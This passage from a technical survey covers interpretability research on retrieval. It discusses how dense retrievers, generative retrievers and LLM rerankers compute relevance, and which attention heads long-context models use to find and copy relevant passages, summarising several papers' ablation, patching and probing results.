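The features of a document's final vector can't explain how the layers computed it. If two retrievers produced identical vectors for every text but computed them in different ways, an autoencoder trained on those vectors would find the same features in both, and steering would have the same effects. A "snow" feature with a value of 4 doesn't show whether an attention head counted the word, or whether "winter" and "centimetres" would have been enough to produce that value.

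Steering is a causal test, but only of the step from vector to score, whose formula was already known. O'Neill and colleagues describe their edits as causal manipulations, and Cai and colleagues present theirs as behavioural evidence for an explanation. Kang and colleagues call the link between features and results "correlational, rather than causal", which seems too modest, because changing a feature is an intervention. The experiments add evidence that a labelled direction picks out the documents its label suggests, but they don't test the step from text to vector.

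Training autoencoders further inside the network is one way to reach it. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains one for each layer of a retriever and compares a query's features before and after words are added. This can show the layer at which a feature appears, but finding what produced it requires patching between layers. TAS-B would be a good model to start with, because Park and colleagues have already trained autoencoders on its embeddings. Someone could append "snowfall" to a document again, patch only head 0.9, and record whether a snow feature grows in the document vector or many unrelated features shift a little.

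## How do generative models name or judge a relevant document?

A generative retriever produces a document's identifier from information stored in its weights, while a language model that judges relevance has the document in its prompt. Both output a token, either the identifier or a word such as "yes", so researchers can use the logit lens on them more easily than on rerankers that output a score.

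### One output token per document

Reusch and Belinkov (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, trained five generative retrievers from T5-large, a Google encoder-decoder language model. The training data came from two question-answering collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They added one token to the vocabulary for each document, and each model learned to output that token when given either the document's first 32 tokens or a query that the document answers. The model covering the fewest documents, 10,000, ranked a relevant one in its top ten for 63.9% of test queries. The model covering all of Natural Questions did so for 48.0%.

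The encoder turns the query into one vector per token. The decoder begins with a generic start token, so its residual stream is a single vector. Each of its 24 layers has three components that add to this vector:

- Self-attention has only one position to attend to, so it merely applies a linear transformation.
- Cross-attention uses the decoder's vector to decide which of the encoder's vectors to read. It is the only route from the search query to the decoder.
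- The MLP transforms the result.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix produces a logit for every word and every document. Each document has its own row in this matrix, and its logit is essentially the dot product of that row with the decoder's final vector. This last step resembles dense retrieval, except that the model learns each document's vector directly during training instead of computing it from the document's text.

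To test whether the encoder stores the documents, Reusch and Belinkov trained four more models on the smallest collection, each time leaving out a different ten documents. They combined each model's encoder with the full model's decoder and searched for the ten documents that the encoder had never seen. The four combined models ranked 8, 7, 8 and 8 of the ten first. With the original T5 encoder, which had no retrieval training, the decoder still ranked the right document first for most of the queries that the full model had answered correctly. A few documents fell below rank 1,000, and the average rank was about 22.

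So the encoder doesn't need to have stored a document for the decoder to find it. The nine failures may be due to the missing documents or to pairing a decoder with an encoder from a different training run. Testing a hybrid with an encoder from a second run on all 10,000 documents would distinguish between these explanations.

### Three stages in the decoder

Reusch and Belinkov measured how much each component adds to the decoder's vector and named three stages. MLPs contribute most in layers 0–6 (priming), cross-attention peaks in layers 7–17 (bridging), and MLPs dominate again in layers 18–23 (interaction). In the interaction stage, before the final layer, the components add vectors almost directly opposite to those the early MLPs added, so the decoder seems to remove what those MLPs added.

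A large contribution may still not affect the answer, so they tested the components by ablation. Removing a component from one layer had no visible effect, possibly because of redundancy, so they replaced the output of each type of component with its average throughout a whole stage. Of the queries for which the model had originally ranked a relevant document first, the table gives the percentage that lost first place after this replacement.

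| Component and collection | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, 10,000 documents | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Self-attention, all of Natural Questions | 1.8 | 5.4 | 11.8 |
| Cross-attention, 10,000 documents | 4.6 | 20.5 | 42.9 |
| Cross-attention, all of Natural Questions | 16.0 | 53.3 | 50.8 |
| MLPs, 10,000 documents | 0.8 | 5.6 | 48.2 |
| MLPs, all of Natural Questions | 3.4 | 17.5 | 71.5 |

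In the smallest model, replacing the early MLPs' output with zero instead of the average moved the relevant document out of first place for 93% of the queries. These MLPs therefore supply something that later layers need but that hardly varies between queries. The architecture makes this likely, because the decoder's vector is the same for every query until cross-attention adds information from the encoder.

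Reusch and Belinkov also replaced components' outputs with those of the original T5-large on the same input, to see which components retrieval training had changed. In the three models they report, replacing the MLP outputs in either of the first two stages displaced the right document for 5% to 15% of queries, compared with 74% to 93% in the last stage. Much of the early and middle processing may therefore come from T5's pretraining.

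They then combined the least harmful changes by removing self-attention everywhere, removing cross-attention from the first stage, and replacing the MLP outputs in the first two stages with their averages. This left 23 of the 72 components active. On test queries, the five reduced models ranked a correct document first 78% to 94% as often as the original models did. This is good evidence that the remaining components account for most of the models' retrieval performance, but the circuit is still coarse because each component is a whole attention layer or MLP.

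The logit lens helps separate the roles of cross-attention and the MLPs. In the smallest model, the MLP outputs alone kept the right document first for two thirds of the queries and in the top ten for the rest. The cross-attention outputs alone never put it in the top 100.

Cross-attention instead promotes ordinary words. For the query "who won the football championship in 2002", one head in layer 16 raised the logits of "football", "soccer" and "NFL", while another raised "year" and its German equivalent. Document identifiers make up about a quarter of the smallest model's vocabulary, but only 2.3% of the 1,000 tokens that the middle-stage heads promote most.

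Reusch and Belinkov also calculated which earlier outputs activate the neurons in the last-stage MLPs. Most of the activation came from cross-attention, which in turn depended mostly on the early MLPs. They propose that the early MLPs prepare the decoder to read the query, cross-attention brings in related words, and the last-stage MLPs convert these into a document identifier. The calculation supports this order, but testing the connections by changing them would require path patching.

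They conclude that the late MLPs probably store the information about the collection. The rows of the unembedding matrix could also store some of it, and the experiments don't separate the two, because every hybrid and every ablation kept the full model's matrix. One test would be to add a new document by training only its row, with all other weights frozen. If the model then found the document for new queries, the MLPs would not need to store anything specific to it.

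### Larger collections and longer identifiers

The division into stages fits the smallest model best. For models trained on more data, Reusch and Belinkov suggest that the priming stage may continue beyond layer 6, because the MLPs of the first two stages seem about equally important. But priming should work the same way for every query. In the model trained on all of Natural Questions, replacing the MLP outputs in layers 7–17 with their averages displaced the right document for 17.5% of queries, so some of these MLPs probably already process the query.

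Much larger collections would require a different design. Reusch and Belinkov cite a comparison in which generative retrievers did worse than traditional methods on a collection of more than eight million documents. T5-large uses vectors of 1,024 entries, so an unembedding matrix for eight million documents would contain about eight billion parameters, roughly ten times T5-large's total.

A model can avoid this by writing each identifier as a sequence of tokens. With 256 possible tokens in each of three positions, it can name 16.8 million documents. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) gives the probability of an identifier as a product, which for three tokens is

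P(z1, z2, z3 | query) = P(z1 | query) × P(z2 | query, z1) × P(z3 | query, z1, z2)

The search keeps only the most promising partial identifiers. *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how a prefix tree restricts it to valid identifiers. If the search discards the correct first token, it loses every document whose identifier begins with that token, however well the later tokens would have matched.

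Self-attention would probably matter more in such a model, because the decoder could attend to the tokens it has already produced. The late MLPs would also have a different task if thousands of documents share a first token, because they would have to select a group of documents before distinguishing between its members. The three stages might repeat for each token, or the decoder might read most of what it needs from the query at the first token.

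### Judging a document in the prompt

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges relevance. They didn't fine-tune the model, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. A "pointwise" prompt asks whether a document answers the query, and a "pairwise" prompt asks whether the first of two documents is more relevant than the second. The model answers both with "yes" or "no", and they measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

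The experiments used 100 queries sampled from each of MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Each query came with a relevant document and a non-relevant one from BM25's top 100 results, with the longer document cut to the length of the shorter. The pointwise test patched activations from the run with the relevant document into the run with the non-relevant one. In the pairwise test, the two runs contained the same documents in opposite orders.

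Patches at the document's tokens had the largest effect in the early layers, up to 0.64 for the MLP in layer 0 with pairwise prompts. Patches at the instruction's tokens had an effect in the middle layers. From layer 15 onward, the effects at these positions fell towards zero, while those at the last token of the prompt grew. Patching the attention output of layer 15 at the last token had an effect of 0.35 with pointwise prompts.

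Liu and colleagues infer that early MLPs capture the meaning of the document, middle layers combine it with the instruction, and later layers produce the answer. The large effect in layer 0 is weak evidence that early MLPs capture meaning. The pointwise runs differ only in the document's words, so restoring an early layer's output at all of those words restores much of the document itself. Where the effects appear in the middle layers is more informative, because the experiment doesn't determine it in advance. It also roughly agrees with a result from a different method. In *Where Relevance Emerges*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that attention in layer 18 of a Llama 3.1 8B model gave the best ranking of any single layer.

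The query's tokens come after the document and are identical in both pointwise runs, so any effect there must come from information about the document that has reached the query's position. Three heads stood out (8.11, 10.1 and 10.2), though the strongest had an effect of only about 0.1. Patching only their attention from query to document gave results similar to patching their output, with correlations across heads of 0.65 for pointwise prompts and 0.82 for pairwise ones. So part of these heads' contribution depends on where they attend in the document.

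At the last token, heads 15.4 and 31.1 had by far the largest effects. Projecting the output of 31.1 onto the vocabulary consistently gave "yes" or "no" as the top token, so this head seems to write the answer. The top tokens for 15.4 looked random. Liu and colleagues suspect that 15.4 carries a signal that later layers have to process.

### The same layers for both prompts

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt by ranking the layers by their patching effects for each and calculating the rank-biased overlap, which is 0 for rankings that share nothing and 1 for identical ones. Their setting gives most of the weight to the few highest-ranked layers. For attention, the overlap exceeded 0.5 everywhere except at the document's tokens. For MLPs, it approached 0.8 at the last token but was lower elsewhere.

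Two random rankings of 32 layers would have an overlap of about 0.1, so the similarity is real. But the overlap can't establish the universal mechanism for relevance that Liu and colleagues describe. Two tasks may use different heads in the same layer, and the prompts here also share an output format. In a pilot with "document A" and "document B" as the possible answers, the early layers behaved much as before, but the late layers differed considerably at the last token.

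In the knockout tests of individual heads, Liu and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest effects at each of four positions and replaced their outputs with averages. They measured judgments by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 0.5 for random answers on this balanced data. For reranking, they used the top 20 BM25 results for TREC 2019 queries. The original BM25 order had an nDCG@10 of 0.51.

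| Heads replaced | Judgment, pointwise | Judgment, pairwise | Reranking, pointwise | Reranking, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 20 for the document | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 for the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 for the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 20 for the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
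| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The random control makes this stronger evidence than the ablation of MiniLM's matching heads. Fewer than a tenth of the model's heads are necessary for both tasks, and because the reranking queries come from another test set, the result is not specific to the queries used to find the heads. The role of these heads is less clear, because removing the last-token heads causes most of the damage and would spoil the answer even if earlier layers had already judged relevance correctly. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the heads they found are sufficient by themselves.

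A probe can check whether a model contains relevance information that its answer does not reflect. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, trained linear probes on the last prompt token of six models to predict human relevance judgments. The probes generally worked best in the middle-to-late or late layers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe's agreement with the human labels was 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.19 for the model's own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answers did slightly better, at 0.38 to the probe's 0.35.

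Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that turning the internal signal into a written answer may distort it. That is possible, but the probe has an advantage because it learns from human labels how often to predict relevance. Human assessors gave 68% of the pairs the lowest grade, while Llama gave it to only 24%. A fairer comparison would first use the same labels to adjust the cut-off on the model's output logits.

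### Swapping a document or changing a word

Liu and colleagues swapped whole documents because changing a few words usually isn't enough to make a relevant document irrelevant. For the query "average snowfall nyc", a relevant page might give the figure in centimetres and an irrelevant one might describe a famous blizzard in New York. These pages differ in vocabulary, style and subject as well as in whether they answer the question. If patching a head restores the answer "yes", the head may respond to a measurement, the absence of a story or the judgment that the page is relevant.

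By contrast, the TAS-B experiments append "snowfall" to a document, which changes little besides the word count, so any head that stands out is probably related to that word. But this tests only one component of relevance, and the added word may not change a language model's answer at all.

Averaging over 100 queries also favours components that matter for every query. Documents are relevant for different reasons, so a head that recognises measurements matters for only some query-document pairs, while a head that writes "yes" matters for all of them. Swapping whole documents is therefore a good way to find where the model collects and outputs its judgment, but a poor way to find the evidence for it. This may be why the last-token heads have such large effects while the query-document heads barely reach 0.1.

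In a follow-up on the same model, *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) kept the query and document fixed and changed only words in the opening description of the model's role, such as "capable" to "unreliable". Patching the document's or query's tokens then had almost no effect. The role information moved from the opening words to the instruction and then to the last token, where the strongest heads were 14.24 and 13.23 rather than the earlier study's 15.4 and 31.1. The task and the model were the same, so the list of important heads depends on the contrast between the two inputs, and neither list is the model's complete circuit for relevance.

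### Probes in fine-tuned rankers

In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan examined four language models fine-tuned on MS MARCO to output a relevance score, three Llama models and one Pythia model. For 500 queries with 100 retrieved documents each, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens. They then trained a separate linear probe to look for each of 19 features that search engineers have long used.

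The probes could predict the number and share of query terms that occur in the document, with R² between 0.95 and 0.98 in all four models. They could also recover the mean term frequency relative to document length and the variance of TF-IDF across query terms, but they found no sign of BM25 scores. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranker, they also found no sign of document length or of the sum or maximum of TF-IDF. They did find document length in the 13-billion-parameter version on MS MARCO data, which Chowdhury and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. As a partial check on whether the models use these features, the researchers estimated how much the identified neurons contribute to the ranking. The contribution of the neuron groups was above the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for the smaller Llama 2 ranker and 84 of 100 for the larger one.

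The high values for coverage may be inflated. Chowdhury and colleagues don't mention keeping all documents for a query in the same data split. If the probe saw other documents for the same query during training, it could largely predict the number of covered terms from the query alone, since BM25's top results tend to contain most of the query's words. Bernardelle and colleagues split their data by query to avoid this leakage.

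The missing BM25 score does not necessarily contradict the BM25-like circuit in MiniLM, a much smaller model with a different architecture and pretraining. Two networks can learn to rank the same data in different ways. The probes also tested for BM25's exact output, whereas the MiniLM circuit gives partial credit for related words. MiniLM's own scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with BM25, so a probe for BM25 scores might well fail there too.

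The way Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the features makes a negative result still harder to interpret. They computed IDF from the 100 documents retrieved for each query. "Snowfall" is rare on the web but might occur in 90 of the 100 results for a snowfall query, and the usual formula then gives

log((100 − 90 + 0.5) / (90 + 0.5)) ≈ −2.2

The rare word now counts as a very common one. The ranker processes each document without access to the other 99, so it couldn't calculate this value even if it had learned BM25 perfectly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the variance of TF-IDF uses the same IDF values and the probes did find it. Averaging over tokens may also hide a signal that exists at only a few positions, such as the query words where MiniLM collects its matches.

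A more direct comparison would look for the circuit's parts, such as heads that match words and a weight for word rarity. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) come closer to this in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, which studies RankLLaMA-7B, one of the four models. Its fine-tuning trained small additional matrices and left the original weights unchanged, so the researchers could switch off the changes to attention one head or layer at a time.

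The attention changes in layers 10–18 mattered most. Keeping them in only six neighbouring layers of this region raised nDCG by more than 0.4 over the original model, out of a possible gain of 0.71. But the MLP changes stayed on throughout, so they account for an unknown part of that gain. The test was also easy, with one relevant passage among 99 random ones for each of 50 queries.

Perlman and colleagues then compared attention before and after fine-tuning. Attention to rare words increased in layers 8–19, and attention from document to query increased in layers 8–22. Both changes would fit a BM25-like mechanism. But attention between identical words, which one might have expected to increase too, mostly decreased from layer 11 onward. These general trends don't rule out a small group of matching heads like MiniLM's. The original Llama 2 may also have had such heads, in which case fine-tuning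 would only have needed to connect them to the score.

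## How do language models find the relevant passage in a long context?

To answer a question about a long document, a language model has to move information from a few words of the document to the position where it writes the answer, possibly across more than 100,000 tokens. Only attention heads move information between positions, so researchers look for the heads responsible. They have selected heads by what the heads copy, where they attend and what they write, and each criterion produces a different list.

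### From induction heads to retrieval heads

Induction heads are the simplest case of lookup in context. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. This works for repeated names, but the words of a question don't usually come right before the answer in the document.

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy the text needed to answer a question, and called them retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes these heads, which copy a distant span that the query requires, from induction heads, which respond to local repetition.

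Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if the head's highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model is generating that same token. The head's score is

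copy score = needle tokens that the head copies / all needle tokens

Suppose that the needle is just "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and that the model repeats it correctly. An invented head might behave like this:

| Token the model writes | Token with the head's highest attention | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | "a" in the needle | yes |
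| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | the first token of the input | no |
| Dolores | "Park" in the needle | no |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |

The copy score is 4/6, or about 0.67. This score can't fully separate retrieval heads from induction heads, because once the model has written "Dolores", an induction head would also attend to "Park" and raise its score by copying it. Some retrieval heads may therefore be induction heads that work over long distances.

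Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long contexts, twelve heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts.

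The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, which suggests that pretraining creates most of these heads. Correlations between families were below 0.1, but these are not very informative, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and head 10.5 in one model need not correspond to head 10.5 in another.

### What happens without them

Wu and colleagues then masked the heads with the highest scores. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less damage. Answers got gradually worse as more of the high-scoring heads were masked. Without the strongest heads, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and with more heads masked, it made up a fluent answer, such as going to the beach. When unmasked models made up an answer, their retrieval heads attended mainly to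 the first token of the input, much as idle heads in TAS-B attend to the separator token.

The heads also matter for more natural questions. Masking them lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, masking hardly affected performance when the model answered directly, but reduced it considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps.

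Random heads are a fairly weak control because they come from all layers, while retrieval heads may not. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) therefore adds a control group drawn from the same layers as the retrieval heads. It finds that masking 58 retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, causes severe failures at every context length and needle position. Masking heads identified in 8,000-token contexts reduced accuracy to 0.0% for images and 9.1% for text in contexts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, so the same heads remain necessary in much longer contexts.

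### Selecting heads by attention from the query

A test for copying can miss attention heads that retrieve relevant text, because the answer may not repeat the words that led to it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the Eiffel Tower from which a model has to infer the answer "Yuki". The test would miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" while the model writes "Yuki", even if the answer depends on that head.

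Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score a head by how much attention the words of the query give to the relevant passage. For a query q and a head h, the score is

QRscore(h) = (1 / |q|) × Σ A(t → s)

where |q| is the number of query tokens, A(t → s) is the head's attention weight from query token t to passage token s, and the sum covers every such pair. If a query has four tokens and they give the relevant passage 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention, the score is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues average it over a set of examples and keep the highest-scoring heads, which they call QRHeads. The examples need a label for the relevant passage but no written answer. They used 70 questions about long chat histories from a benchmark called LongMemEval, and 128 questions from Natural Questions for document ranking.

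In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 32 heads by this score (the QRHeads) include only 8 of the top 32 by copy score, although two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share just one on average. Masking the QRHeads caused almost complete failure on the needle test. Masking the 32 copy heads did far less damage, even though that test was used to select them.

Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the data, and further experiments help separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when passages are ranked by the attention of the selected heads. Each set contains 16 heads, except in the row for all heads.

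| Heads | Data used to select them | BEIR, nDCG@10 | LongMemEval, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.375 | 0.598 |
| All | none | 0.428 | 0.732 |
| Copy score | needle test | 0.434 | 0.815 |
| QRscore | needle test | 0.468 | 0.834 |
| QRscore | Natural Questions | 0.475 | 0.839 |
| QRscore | LongMemEval | 0.471 | 0.856 |

The new score accounts for most of the improvement over copy heads on BEIR, but on chat histories realistic data helps about as much as the new score.

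To improve reasoning over long texts, Zhang and colleagues run the model twice. They use the QRHeads' attention from the first run to select the most relevant parts of the text, and on the second run the model answers from those parts alone. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they report gains of more than 10% over reading the full text, both on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, which tests whether a model can tell if claims about books are true.

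This approach did not always help the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The model's accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 28.1% to 48.6%, but on CLIPPER it fell slightly, from 25.2% to 24.4%, even though the five selected chapters included 94.6% of the relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models have more trouble generating answers than finding the evidence.

### Attention as a ranking method

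A system can also use these attention weights directly to rank search results. In-context re-ranking, a method by Chen, Gutiérrez and Su, puts all candidate documents into one prompt, with the query at the end so that its tokens can attend to every document. As Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, explain, the method adds up the attention from the query to each document over all heads:

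score(d) = Σ [attention from the query to d − attention from "N/A" to d]

The subtracted term comes from a second run in which "N/A" replaces the query. Subtracting it removes attention that a document would get from any query, perhaps because the document is long or full of punctuation. The model generates no text, so it can't return a malformed ranking.

QRHeads improve on this by leaving out heads that add mostly noise, but Tran and colleagues point out a flaw in their selection. Suppose that head A gives the relevant document 0.30 of its attention and a distractor 0.35, while head B gives them 0.10 and 0.02. QRscore prefers A, which ranks the wrong document first. Tran and colleagues instead select heads by a softmax over documents:

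CoRe(h) = exp(s⁺ / t) / [exp(s⁺ / t) + Σ exp(s⁻ / t)]

Here s⁺ is the head's attention to the relevant document, each s⁻ is its attention to a distractor, and the constant t controls how strongly the score responds to differences in attention. How the heads are chosen matters most when the distractors are close to the right answer. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, eight QRHeads in a Mistral model reached an nDCG@10 of 0.715, all heads together reached 0.811, and eight heads chosen by the CoRe score reached 0.852.

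*Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) selects heads separately for each query. The method first searches for the combination of up to eight heads that gives the best ranking on each training query, then trains a small network, RouteHead, to predict useful heads from the query alone.

In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that documents in the middle of a long candidate list receive almost equal attention, which makes them hard to rank. They use 211 queries from MS MARCO to train selected heads in the language model itself to give more attention to the better of two documents with neighbouring relevance grades.

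The table gives nDCG@10. Results are comparable only within a column, because the columns differ in language model, document collections and number of candidates.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, 11 BEIR collections, 200 candidates | Llama-3.1-8B, BRIGHT, 100 candidates | Qwen3-4B, 11 other test sets, 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.388 |
| All heads | 0.485 | 0.162 | 0.401 |
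| Copy heads | not reported | not reported | 0.385 |
| QRHeads | 0.500 | 0.181 | 0.447 |
| CoRe heads | 0.475 | 0.195 | 0.443 |
| RouteHead | 0.505 | 0.198 | not reported |
| HeadRank | not reported | not reported | 0.467 |

BRIGHT's queries, which include coding and mathematics problems, take some reasoning to match with relevant documents. QRHeads do better than CoRe heads on BEIR and worse on BRIGHT, so the best fixed set depends on the task. RouteHead beats the better fixed set by only 0.005 and 0.003 on the two benchmarks, so selecting heads for each query adds little with this model. However, Tran and colleagues found CoRe heads ahead of QRHeads on average for all four models in their own BEIR tests, which used other candidates and more collections.

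Much of HeadRank's average advantage over QRHeads comes from the kind of data it was trained on. Two of its eleven test sets use MS MARCO, the source of its training queries. It beats QRHeads by an average of 0.065 on those two and 0.011 on the other nine.

*RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) ranks passages by the attention they receive from a model's written reasoning instead of from the question. A question about the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo doesn't mention Japan, so its tokens may give little attention to a passage on the Japanese economy. In RE³RANK, one model reads the question and candidate passages and writes out its reasoning, which can name Japan. A second model then computes the attention from that reasoning to each passage, using only two heads (23.10 and 21.8 in the version based on Qwen3-4B).

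This version averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.822 over nine question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.791 for QRRanker, a reranker of the same size that uses attention from the question. The benchmarks and candidate lists are different from those in the table, so these figures don't show whether RE³RANK is better than RouteHead or HeadRank. Two of the nine benchmarks, MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, also supplied training questions. This version differs from QRRanker in its training as well as its attention queries. Scoring the same passages with the same trained model, once from the question's tokens and once from the reasoning, would isolate the effect of the reasoning.

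### Does high attention mean that the model uses the passage?

A useful ranking doesn't settle this, since it depends only on where the heads attend. Gema and colleagues therefore measure what each head writes. For one position in the context, they calculate

contribution = a × (u · Wv)

where a is the head's attention to that position, v is the value vector there, W is the head's output matrix and u is the answer token's row in the unembedding matrix. In their illustration, one head gives the Eiffel Tower 0.30 of its attention but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. Their method, LOCOS, adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the typical contribution from an equally long stretch of other text.

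They tested the selected heads on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few words. In Qwen3-8B, they replaced the query vectors of 50 heads with averages, so that the question could no longer guide these heads' attention. The model's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. The same intervention lowered the score only to 0.292 when applied to 50 copy heads, and to 0.148 when applied to heads selected by comparing attention alone between the needle and other text. Performance on simple arithmetic and on recalling facts from memory stayed near its original level, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

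LOCOS doesn't outperform attention-based selection in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads selected by attention lowered the score to 0.118, while ablating 20 heads selected by LOCOS left it at 0.369. LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it can miss heads that act through later layers.

Selecting heads that raise the answer's logit and then showing that the answer gets worse without them is also somewhat circular. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer from other parts of the context, and found little effect. This control is incomplete because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and removing such a head shouldn't hurt the answer.

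Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DYSCO* that a model can fail even when some of its heads attend to roughly the right place. In their test, the model reads a list of the connections in a graph and has to follow a path, looking up one connection at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% by attention, but the total attention on it dropped sharply. In a list of 1,000 connections, the top 5% is 50 connections, so this ranking locates the correct one only roughly.

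Ye and colleagues then used the QRHeads to guide the rest of the model. Before each new token, they select the context tokens these heads attend to most and add log β to the attention logits of those tokens in every head. This multiplies the tokens' weights by β before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. With β = 3, a passage with 0.02 of a head's attention would get about 0.06. The method improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-context benchmarks by up to a relative 25% at 128,000 tokens. This shows that the QRHeads' attention contains information the model can use, but only ablation or patching can test whether the unmodified model receives that information through the QRHeads.

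Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use ablation to train models. They generate one response with the normal model and another with its copy heads masked, then train the model to prefer the first. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking random heads outside this set instead raised it to 47.19, so roughly two thirds of the gain depends on the choice of heads. Qwen3-8B's average at the same length rose from 44.73 to 45.62 with copy heads masked, and slightly more, to 45.86, with random heads masked. Ma and Okazaki attribute Qwen3's smaller gain to its retrieval ability being less concentrated in a few heads.

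### One set of heads or several?

The selection of QRHeads is fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated it with three separate samples of 128 questions, any two lists of the top 64 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 51 to 53 heads in common. Heads selected at 32,000 tokens also worked at 128,000, though those selected at the longer length scored higher on document ranking (67.2 compared with 63.9).

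Ablation results across tasks are more mixed. Removing 50 LOCOS heads from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. In five of the six models that Gema and colleagues tested, removing LOCOS heads also harmed literal copying. But on MuSiQue, removing copy heads hurt performance more than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. In three models, removing copy heads slightly improved BABILong results.

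Other comparisons suggest that some functions are more general than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports largely the same induction heads across datasets, but substantially different heads for learning a task from examples in the prompt. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) separates retrieval heads from "retrieval-transition heads", involved when a model moves between languages. In English, German and Swahili, the two groups shared 2 of their top 15 heads, but about half of their top 50.

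Copy heads and QRHeads show the same pattern, sharing a quarter of their top 32 heads and half of their top 64. The criteria may therefore draw on a common pool of heads but rank them differently. If so, a list of the ten most important retrieval heads depends as much on the selection test as on the model. Gema and colleagues found that rankings differed even within one task. Only two of the ten highest-ranked LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten when they patched heads individually, and they recommend treating the selected heads as a group.

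## How does a language model choose between supplied text and what it remembers?

A language model can find the relevant passage and still give an answer that contradicts it. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, retrieval heads can copy "London", but the model also learned "Warsaw" in training. Knowing how a model produces "Warsaw" when the prompt contains no document helps explain which answer it gives.

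### Recalling a stored fact

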